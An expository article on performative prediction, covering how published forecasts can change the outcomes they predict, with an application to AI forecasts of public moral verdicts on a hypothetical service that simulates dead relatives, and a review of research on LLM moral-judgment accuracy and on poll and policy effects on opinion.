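# Performative Prediction and the Forecasting of Moral Verdicts

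## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose deployed predictions change the data they predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing something. Saying "I apologize," for example, is itself an apology. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) dates the field's beginning to 2020. In one of its guiding examples, a navigation app predicts that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take the road that it jams.

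Moral opinion could react to forecasts too. Suppose a company proposes a service that lets mourners converse with a simulation of a dead relative. An AI system, the forecaster, predicts the acceptance share, which is the fraction of the public who will judge the service acceptable. Each person's judgment is a moral verdict. The service is an example of an option, which here means any technology, policy or practice that people can judge and that an AI may bring into existence.

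If nobody sees the number or acts on it, it is a private forecast, and it is right or wrong in the way a weather forecast is. But if a newspaper prints it, some undecided readers will take "70% will accept this" as a sign that the service is harmless, and others may recoil from it. Or the company may launch the service because of the number, so that people who had never thought about the matter encounter it in a neighbor's living room. Either way the forecast has become public, and the acceptance share that pollsters later measure depends partly on the forecast. Economists and sociologists argued about whether any forecast can be right under those conditions long before anyone asked it about learning algorithms.

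### Self-negating and self-fulfilling forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible. Friedman (2014) recounts the argument in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of early American forecasters. Morgenstern argued that economies are too complex to show regular patterns. His more lasting argument was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes pursued by Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess the other's move, but each guess gives the other a reason to move differently, so the guessing never ends. Morgenstern thought that having more than two players would only make the problem worse.

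A forecast that undoes itself in this way is self-negating. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of a solvent bank in 1932. A rumor of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the following day the bank is insolvent. Merton pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit. He used "self-fulfilling prophecy" more narrowly than most people do now. For him, the prophecy had to be false at the start, and the behavior it provoked had to make it true. In a footnote, he called self-negating forecasts "suicidal prophecy."

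Merton also saw that the prophet of the bank's collapse can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. Likewise, an AI that publishes a forecast of 70% acceptance gets a perfect score if a poll then comes in at 70%, but no one can tell from the score alone whether the AI predicted public opinion or changed it.

It is easy to exaggerate how strongly real forecasts move people. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, describes how the odds of Joe Biden's withdrawal on the betting site Polymarket reportedly rose from about 19% before the presidential debate of June 2024 to roughly 50% the next day, after which donors and journalists could react to the odds as well as the debate. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused the panic, and reads the earlier research as showing much weaker effects on ordinary voters than on political insiders. An acceptance share describes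 the general public, which is a reason not to assume that publishing a forecast of it would change it much.

### A forecast that survives publication

Two replies to the pessimists appeared in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They accepted that people react to forecasts, and asked whether a forecast could account for the reaction accurately enough to come true anyway.

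The argument is short when the forecast is a single number. Write p for the forecast made public and R(p) for the acceptance share that results; R is the response function. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Now follow the gap R(p) − p as p runs from 0 to 1:

- At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which is zero or more, because a share cannot fall below 0.
- At p = 1 the gap is R(1) − 1, which is zero or less, because a share cannot exceed 1.
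- If R is continuous, so that the result never jumps as the forecast slides, the gap cannot get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero.

A forecast equals its own result when the gap between them is zero. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with a square and a dashed diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same guarantee for forecasts of several quantities at once.

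The direction of the reaction doesn't affect whether any forecast can come true, but it does affect how many can. If higher forecasts lower acceptance, which is the case that looked hopeless to Morgenstern, R slopes downward and the gap falls steadily, so exactly one forecast comes true, provided R is continuous. If higher forecasts raise acceptance, R may cross the diagonal more than once. This happens with Merton's bank, where a widely believed forecast of survival and a widely believed forecast of collapse would each have come true.

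*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) ties the two patterns to "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers," who do the same as they expect others to do. In its model, people revise their expectations after each error. If a group has many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If the group consists entirely of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private one exists.

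Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, trace a line from the 1954 result to John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, which treated the reaction to forecasts as if it made no difference. They add that the 1954 papers had shown only that this was possible.

The theorem shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Palacio-Vera points out that to compute one, the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and it may never learn that.

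The 1954 result also assumes that reactions are continuous, which may not hold. Imagine that newspapers report only whether a forecast finds a majority in favor, and that the public reacts against the headline: 80% accept the service after any forecast below 50%, and 20% accept it after any forecast of 50% or more. No forecast can then come true. Polakow and colleagues cite work by Henshel, who thought continuous reactions so unlike real social life that the result rarely applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, made a broader objection. It argued that the main thing Simon had to show was sociological, and that Brouwer's theorem could not show it. For acceptance shares, the objection to continuity is stronger in some cases than in others. If people differ in how strongly a published number sways them, their average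 reaction should be fairly smooth. But decisions based on a forecast tend to have cutoffs. A company that launches only when the forecast exceeds 60% may create a jump in R at 60%.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

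*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomize. In the headline example, a forecaster could toss a fair coin between publishing 49% and publishing 50%. Acceptance would be 80% half the time and 20% the other half, averaging 50%, while the forecasts would average 49.5%. The paper proves much more generally that an algorithm can efficiently learn such forecasts from observed reactions, without knowing the response function beforehand, and can make them match outcomes on average within many subgroups as well. But the algorithm has to try its forecasts out on the public. Forecasts can also match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

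### The machine-learning version

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) extended the problem from single forecasts to predictive models. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model here is a rule that predicts an outcome y from the features x of a case, such as an applicant's income. The rule has adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case z = (x, y). A common choice is squared error, (prediction − outcome)². The goal of ordinary supervised learning is to find the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of cases.

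Perdomo and colleagues drop the word "fixed." Their distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that follows its deployment. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters now appear in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model changes both its loss on a given public and the public itself. The framework therefore needs two definitions of a good model. A performatively stable model would stay the same if retrained on the data that results from its use, while a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any available model.

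Sensitivity measures how strongly the world reacts. The map D is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other. At ε = 0 the data do not depend on the model, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. For yes-or-no verdicts and a single published share, the earth mover's distance is the difference between two acceptance shares, so the smallest valid ε is the steepest slope of R, upward or downward.

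Under the basic distribution map, deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This may be nearly true of traffic, but it is doubtful for moral opinion, because a public that has already lived through one controversy over simulated relatives will probably react differently to the second forecast. Researchers have extended the framework so that the previous distribution affects the next one. Evidence is also a concern, since Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Experiments generally use synthetic data, or real data with an assumed reaction added.

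For verdicts, a simpler special case is often enough. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) consider situations in which predictions can change outcomes but not features. Some American school districts, for example, predict each student's chance of graduating and direct help to those at risk. The prediction cannot change a student's past test scores, but it can change whether the student graduates. It can also make a good model look bad, because a student the model correctly flags may graduate after getting help. Formally, the probability of the outcome depends on the person's features and on the prediction for that person.

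A forecast about the simulation service fits this case reasonably well if it changes people's verdicts but not their age, religion or experience of bereavement. It fits less well if the forecaster publishes separate numbers for separate groups, because young people may react to the forecast for the old. It does not fit if the forecaster also redesigns the service, because that changes what people are judging.

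Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give three differences between this framework and the work of the 1950s:

1. Predictions come from parametric models, which may be unable to represent the truth even when nobody reacts. The 1954 argument took perfect private prediction for granted. Without it, a stable model need not be an optimal one.
2. Individuals have features as well as outcomes, and both can react. In the older work only the outcome did.
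3. The causal force lies in many individual predictions. In macroeconomics it lay in one central forecast about the whole economy.

On the third point, a published acceptance share resembles the older case more than the newer one because everybody sees the same number. A system that predicts each person's verdict and uses the prediction to decide what to show them belongs with the newer case. None of this work is about moral verdicts, and no published study appears to apply the full framework to them. The definitions and theorems above are established, but applying them to acceptance shares is an inference.

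### An invented example

A small numerical example makes the later arguments easier to check. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of how any real public behaves.

Before anyone publishes a forecast, a survey finds that 45% of the public considers the simulation service acceptable. Once forecasts are public, the acceptance share follows

R(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p.

A published forecast of 0% would result in 30% acceptance, and a forecast of 100% would result in 80%. Overall public acceptance rises by five points for each additional ten points of forecast, so the slope, which is also the sensitivity, is 0.5 everywhere. A forecast of 30% would reproduce the survey's 45%. A higher forecast would raise acceptance above that figure, and a lower one would reduce it.

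Each person's verdict y is 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable," and the loss is the squared error (y − p)². The performative risk of a forecast p is the average loss over a public in which a fraction R(p) accepts the service. The forecaster starts with the survey result and does not know R.

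## How well moral verdicts can be predicted when nobody reacts to the forecast

In the invented example, the forecaster got its 45% from a survey. An AI forecaster is most useful when no survey exists, and its accuracy then depends heavily on what it has to predict. People have argued about euthanasia for decades, so the text that AI models learn from is full of their verdicts. But few people have a settled view of a service that simulates dead relatives, so a model has to work out from a description how they would judge it. How they will judge it ten years after launch depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

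A forecaster can try to predict three things: today's verdict on a familiar option, today's verdict on an unfamiliar one, or the verdict on an unfamiliar option after it has existed for years. AI models predict verdicts on familiar options well, at least in the United States. The evidence on unfamiliar options is mixed and mostly indirect, and there is almost none on verdicts years ahead. In the accuracy studies, the people whose answers the models predicted never saw the predictions, so the results show how accurate forecasts can be without feedback.

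### Familiar options

In 2023 the psychologist Danica Dillion and co-authors had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 short moral scenarios from psychology experiments, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together in perfect proportion, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

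Even small models now reach that level on short sentences. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used 17 actions, including donating a kidney to a stranger and selling counterfeit cancer drugs, each written in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. The moral ratings of three open models correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because hardly anyone would rank those two actions in the wrong order. The study mainly tested whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, and some did. For example, one gave a low grammar rating to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children.

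Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate everyday behavior is in various places, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behavior and place, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5 later beat 97.8% of participants. The comparison favors the models somewhat, since they were estimating an average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Some of the errors were odd, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of 2.7 for reading in church, on a scale from 0 to 9, when the average rating was 6.4. Models from different companies also tended to make the same errors, so averaging several models would not remove them.

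Forecasts can correlate highly with public opinion and still have large errors. Suppose that 40%, 50% and 60% of the public accept three options, and a forecaster predicts 20%, 50% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, but two of the forecasts are off by 20 percentage points. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes a similar result from Matthew Grizzard and colleagues. Two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

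For performative risk, the size of the errors matters more than the correlation, and the two measures can rank models differently. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 144 scenarios rated from −4 to 4. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's ratings, 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the open model Qwen-3-32B.

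Estimating an acceptance share also requires more than an average rating, because an average of zero could come from a public that doesn't care or from one split evenly between outrage and delight. Researchers have often estimated the spread of opinion by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as a sample of the public. Dillion and colleagues found this to be one of the weakest methods. Asking the model directly for the fraction of people who would choose each rating, or for the average and spread, generally worked better, although the best method varied by model.

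### Other countries

Most of these results come from Americans. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 models with two international surveys about practices such as divorce, abortion and drinking alcohol. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with national averages in the World Values Survey (55 countries) and 0.62 in a Pew survey (39 countries). Several open models had negative correlations. Across all the models, errors were largest for political violence, suicide and theft.

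Some of that failure probably comes from how the researchers tested the open models. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of a sentence, one calling a practice ethical in a given country and the other calling it unethical. By this method Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.04 on the World Values Survey. When Dillion and colleagues instead asked the same model to estimate average answers in a different survey, the correlation was 0.50.

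That survey covered family life and gender roles in 32 countries. Its results came out in August 2025, after both models in the test had finished training, so neither could have memorized them. But the survey program repeats many of its questions, so both may have learned how people answered in earlier years. GPT-4.1 reached 0.60. Both models did comparatively well on the United States and Italy and badly on France and Japan.

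Predicting individuals was much harder. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the age, sex, education, religion and a few other details of real respondents. Its predictions of their individual answers correlated with their actual answers at only 0.28. A system that chooses what to show each person based on their predicted verdict would have to rely on this much weaker kind of forecast.

### Unfamiliar options

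The 464 scenarios from 2023 had already appeared in published papers, so a model's high score might partly reflect familiar wording. In August 2025 Schröder and colleagues tested this by rewriting 30 of them to change the meaning while keeping nearly all the words. For example, "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him." A group of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 to 4. Four models rated both, including Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

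| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

People changed their ratings far more than the models did. People's rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's stayed near −3.9. Schröder and colleagues concluded that the models responded more to similar wording than to similar meaning.

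Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the new versions made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and a sentence about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. Participants in the reply study found the new versions more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. After the analysis accounted for confusion and disagreement, the models' extra error on these items fell from 1.08 points to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, a gap of that size could easily be real. Dillion and colleagues also tested 72 newly written scenarios that people found easy to understand, and the models' correlations on these were 0.89 to 0.95.

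GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini took part in both studies, so the difference in results must come largely from the scenarios. Confusion is one reason, and another may be that Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning, while Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning but kept the wording almost fixed, which made it misleading. Some of their items were misleading without being absurd. For example, one original scenario described taking a shortcut in a marathon to win, and the new version described running on the course to win. People rated the new version 1.2, while GPT-4o mini rated it −3.9, as if it were still cheating.

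Misleading wording is likely to be a problem for new options, because people describe them in words already used for other things. A description of the simulation service would probably mention speaking to the dead, a phrase that appears in models' training data mostly in writing about séances and fraud. A forecaster might then predict the verdict on séances and fraud instead of the verdict on the service. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, which may be much better at avoiding this mistake.

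More importantly, neither study asked people to judge a technology they had never encountered. The scenarios were about debts, exams, pets and neighbors, so good results on newly written scenarios support forecasts about the simulation service only indirectly. There may also be a less definite verdict to predict. In the reply study, people disagreed most about the scenarios they found most confusing, so they might also disagree about a service that few of them understand.

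It would help if a forecaster's confidence showed when its predictions were likely to be wrong. GPT-5's confidence had almost no relationship to its error in predicting the average rating, though it was a somewhat better guide to how closely the predicted spread of answers matched the real one. Its confidence was also lower where people disagreed more, and it was good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81).

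A forecaster can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared the judgments of five models with those of two groups of people. The story they judged was about a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Models and people broadly matched in rating the doctor's character higher for reporting than for silence, but they differed in the motives they attributed to the doctor. People who read that the doctor reported the fraud rated the doctor's wish to help others no higher than did people who read that the doctor stayed silent, and they rated the wish to harm the colleague somewhat higher. All five models rated the wish to help higher when the doctor reported, by 0.65 to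 3.5 points on a six-point scale, with little or no consistent increase in hostility.

This may not matter for a familiar case, but verdicts on a new option could depend heavily on the motives people see behind it. If the public suspected the simulation company of exploiting grief, a model that classified the company's motive as mainly a wish to comfort mourners would overestimate acceptance. Wu and Dreher did not test this.

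### People who change their answers

Even a model with complete information about today's opinions would make errors, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's answers change. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes.

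Each session had 60 such choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' positions shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognize. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

When participants in the study were asked the same question repeatedly, they gave an answer other than their most frequent one 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. A forecaster that always predicted each person's most frequent answer would therefore be wrong 6 to 20% of the time on these questions. It could do better only by also predicting when people would give a different answer.

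Some of the changes followed a pattern. People were less consistent when a choice involved more trade-offs, and when they took more of the eight facts into account. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models matched, though this relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The most consistent participants relied more and more on the fact they already cared about most, while the least consistent kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

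The researchers then trained AI models to predict the choices. Neural networks trained on one person at a time had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for the 147 who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, error also grew with the number of questions since training. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions tested and just short of significant for the fourth. It was smaller for everyone else. These changes happened within days, without a published forecast or any debate about kidneys in between. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether a person had reconsidered or was just tired, so the choices are not enough to decide which of two conflicting answers should count.

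Individual inconsistency reduces the accuracy of a forecast much less when the forecast is of an acceptance share rather than one person's verdict. Suppose that 45% of the public usually finds the simulation service acceptable, and that each person gives the opposite of their usual answer one time in ten, at random. A large poll would find 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 46% acceptance. A second poll would find almost exactly the same share, even though many people had switched sides, because the switches in each direction would nearly cancel out. If most switches went in one direction, the share would change.

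Disagreement between people sets a further limit. If the true share is s and the private forecast is p, the average squared error from the invented example is

s(1 − s) + (s − p)².

Part of a private forecaster's average squared error remains even when the forecast share is exactly right, because no single number matches both the people who accept the service and the people who reject it. At 45% acceptance, this part is about 0.25, while missing the share by ten points adds only 0.01. The error therefore comes almost entirely from the division of opinion, and better forecasting can do little to reduce it.

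### Verdicts years later

Nobody can yet check an AI's forecast of moral opinion in 2036, so researchers have tested whether models can reproduce past changes in moral opinion. This should be easier than forecasting, since the models learned from text written after most of those changes, and that text may include the survey results.

Recent models still predict moral verdicts poorly. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Some changes were large, such as in Bangladesh, where the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Six models, including GPT-5.4, predicted how people had answered in each year. In 80 to 87% of the cases where opinion had changed noticeably, a model's predictions for the two years were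 both closer to the actual answers from just one of those years. The models tended to get the direction of larger changes right but underestimate their size. Ignorance of the countries doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the researchers had first removed the quarter of questions that each model knew least about.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models. They studied broad values, such as religiosity and tolerance, in 40 countries, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models placed most countries near their latest surveyed position, but their estimates lagged by several years. They understated how far countries had moved, and showed movement in some that had hardly changed. They also rarely reproduced reversals, where a country's values turned back toward an earlier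 position. This is a serious weakness for forecasting how people will judge new technology, because early enthusiasm may not last.

Training on survey data could help. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared data generated by 15 models with seven real surveys, four of which followed people over time. Wu and Dreher cite it as evidence that models reproduce long-term patterns poorly, but it also found early signs that specialized training makes the generated data more realistic. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) showed that training models on past surveys improves their predictions even for topics and survey rounds left out of the training, but left open whether they can follow opinion as it changes. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) addressed this more directly. It attempted to forecast how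 the values of social groups in the United States and China develop from one survey round to the next, and included questions on emerging issues that the model had not seen. However, people may have discussed an issue for years before it appears in a survey.

A stricter test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. One such model, talkie-1930-13b, was trained on English text published before 1930, and the ProgressGym project has built models of earlier centuries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) gave the 1930 model 12 moral questions from later opinion surveys and tested whether people today could guess the model's verdicts. It did not ask the model to forecast how the public would answer decades later, although the same materials would allow that test.

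No published study appears to have asked an AI to forecast the verdict on an option before the option existed, then compared the forecast with surveys taken years after the option was introduced. To measure private accuracy, the study would also have to keep the forecast from influencing anyone in the meantime. That would be difficult if the company that asked for the forecast used it to decide whether to launch.

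## How a published forecast or a new option changes the verdict

A forecast can change the verdict by showing people what others think, or by leading a company to launch the option. The AI may also give people advice or arguments along with the forecast. Some people may turn against an option because they hear that everyone is about to accept it. The response function R combines all these reactions.

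The slope is the change in acceptance divided by the change in the published figure. If raising the published figure from 40% to 60% raises acceptance by 4 points, the slope is 4/20 = 0.2. Researchers can calculate this only if they varied a number. Most experiments on moral opinion varied something else, such as whether an AI argued for or against an action, so they measure an effect but can't be used to calculate a slope.

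### Learning what other people think

The clearest measurement of a slope comes from an experiment in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (Rothschild and Malhotra, 2014), which surveyed 234 Americans about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and publicly financing elections. Participants gave the probability that they would vote for each policy in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they read that, according to the best available polls, a certain percentage of Americans supported the policy. The researchers had actually picked the percentage at random, between 20% and 80%. Participants then gave their probability again.

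The table converts the results into slopes. The last column gives the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Change in support when the stated figure rises from 20% to 80% | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Free trade | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
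| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| People who began at exactly 50%, all policies | 18.8 points | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.45 |

People with firm views hardly reacted. In the model behind the last row, the effect is smaller the further a person's first answer was from 50%, and it is zero for people who began at 0% or 100%.

Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade had the largest effect because the issue did not divide the parties much, many people had no firm opinion on it, and people did not know what others thought. In a follow-up survey, the median guess about public support for free trade was exactly 50%. All three conditions would probably hold for the simulation service, so a slope of 0.2 or 0.3 seems a better guess for its first published forecast than the overall 0.14. With that slope, publishing a forecast of 70% instead of 45% would raise acceptance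 by 5 to 8 points if everyone saw it. The slope of 0.5 in the invented example is above every interval in the table, so its imaginary public is more reactive than the people in this experiment were.

The three policies were not especially moral issues. Participants saw one number once and answered immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Toff (2018), in *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, found further evidence that news reports about the public's policy preferences can reinforce those preferences, though only under some conditions.

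A larger experiment on more moral questions found no significant effect. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, asked 4,582 Norwegians whether the country should accept more Syrian refugees than planned, whether measles vaccination should be mandatory for children, or both. Some people first saw a pie chart of the previous group's answers, and their own answers became the chart for the next group. The first charts came from only 10 to 15 people, so they were likely to misrepresent public opinion. The first refugee chart did, showing 40% agreement, while the next two groups that saw charts agreed at rates of 52% and 61%. If people had strongly followed the charts, the early error should have carried through later groups. It did not, and people who saw a chart did not differ significantly from those who didn't in any round.

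This result is compatible with a small slope. At a slope of 0.14, a chart that was 20 points too low would reduce agreement by about 3 points. Each round compared two groups of roughly 210 people, and the difference between groups of that size typically varies by about 5 points by chance. But the experiment makes a slope near 1 unlikely.

A published forecast changes people's verdicts only if it changes what they believe others think, and that belief then changes their own view. The slope is roughly the product of these two effects. The refugee charts did not significantly change people's beliefs about public opinion, perhaps because the issue was already covered heavily in the news. The vaccination charts did, and people who revised their beliefs also tended to move their own opinions in the same direction, but support was already so high that it had little room to rise. Most people would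 have no idea what others think of the simulation service, so a forecast could change their beliefs a great deal.

On both issues, 25 to 29% fewer people chose the middle answer after seeing a chart. This could raise the measured share of people who accept an option even if nobody's sympathies changed. Suppose 40% accept an option, 40% reject it and 20% are neutral. If a quarter of the neutral group picks a side, split evenly between the two, acceptance rises to 42.5%.

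Experiments on moral dilemmas suggest that a majority's influence may depend on which side it takes. In trolley dilemmas, people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, gave participants made-up figures for how earlier participants had answered. In two studies, people conformed to majorities that refused the sacrifice on principle, but not to majorities that favored it for its results. If this held for new options, a forecast that most people will reject the simulation service as wrong in principle would lower acceptance, while a forecast that most will accept it for its benefits would have little effect. R would therefore be steep in one part of its range and nearly flat in another.

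It is too early to build that asymmetry into a response function, because experiments with Russian participants found the reverse. Bostyn and Roets also recorded only people's final answers, so they couldn't observe anyone changing their mind. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, designed a test that also records people's answers before they see the majority. There is better evidence that people conform at all. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 363 people rate moral decisions alone and again after seeing other people's ratings online. Their ratings tended to move toward the group.

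The majority may also have less influence when it consists of AIs. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a majority of AI agents had a weaker effect on how much people changed their opinions when the question was about values than when it was about information.

In all of these experiments, participants learned what others think now, whereas a forecast is about what others will think. Readers may give a forecast less weight because it could be wrong, or more weight if they want to be on the side that is gaining support. Nobody appears to have measured the slope for a forecast of moral opinion.

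### When the option becomes real

A forecast can also affect the verdict by leading a company to launch the option, even if the public never reads the forecast. Opinion may then improve simply because the option exists. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested this in three field studies, each timed around the day an expected change took effect.

In the first study, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles and 50 in the following week. The later group viewed the ban more positively. In Ontario, which was about to ban smoking on restaurant patios and in parks, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Those who answered again after the ban lowered their estimates, as if to persuade themselves that they were losing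 little, while those who answered again just before the ban did not. The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. In the three days afterward, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as more negative. The shift appeared even among people who disliked his performance at the inauguration.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that polls about a planned change overestimate how much opposition will remain once it happens. If so, even a perfectly accurate survey of opinion about the simulation service before launch would underestimate its acceptance afterward.

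The timing is the strongest part of this evidence, because people had learned little about the bottle ban or the presidency in a few days. But the San Francisco samples were tiny, the Ontario study measured memory instead of approval, and the published results show the direction of the change more clearly than its size. The effect might also be weaker for a new product. Laurin's explanation is that people rationalize what they feel stuck with, and nobody has to talk to a simulated relative, whereas everyone in San Francisco was stuck with the bottle ban.

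*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* reports an experiment in which some people read about a COVID travel pass as the status quo and others did not, which avoids the problem of comparing different dates. Reading the status quo version made Americans rate the pass as more important and agree less with four of five statements that it was unfair. These judgments are closer to moral verdicts than attitudes toward a president are, although the pass existed only in the description.

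Over longer periods, the evidence varies by issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while the Court's same-sex marriage decision had a smaller effect on attitudes. But *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* reports that, in research comparing regions of the United States and Europe, attitudes toward gay people were already improving and improved much faster after same-sex marriage became legal. These results can't isolate the effect of a practice becoming normal, because other things also change after a law passes, including how often people meet married gay couples.

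The psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues found that people tend to assume that whatever has existed longer is better. In the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?*, they suggest that this assumption could give legitimacy even to practices such as torture. If so, whether people accept an option would depend partly on how long it has existed.

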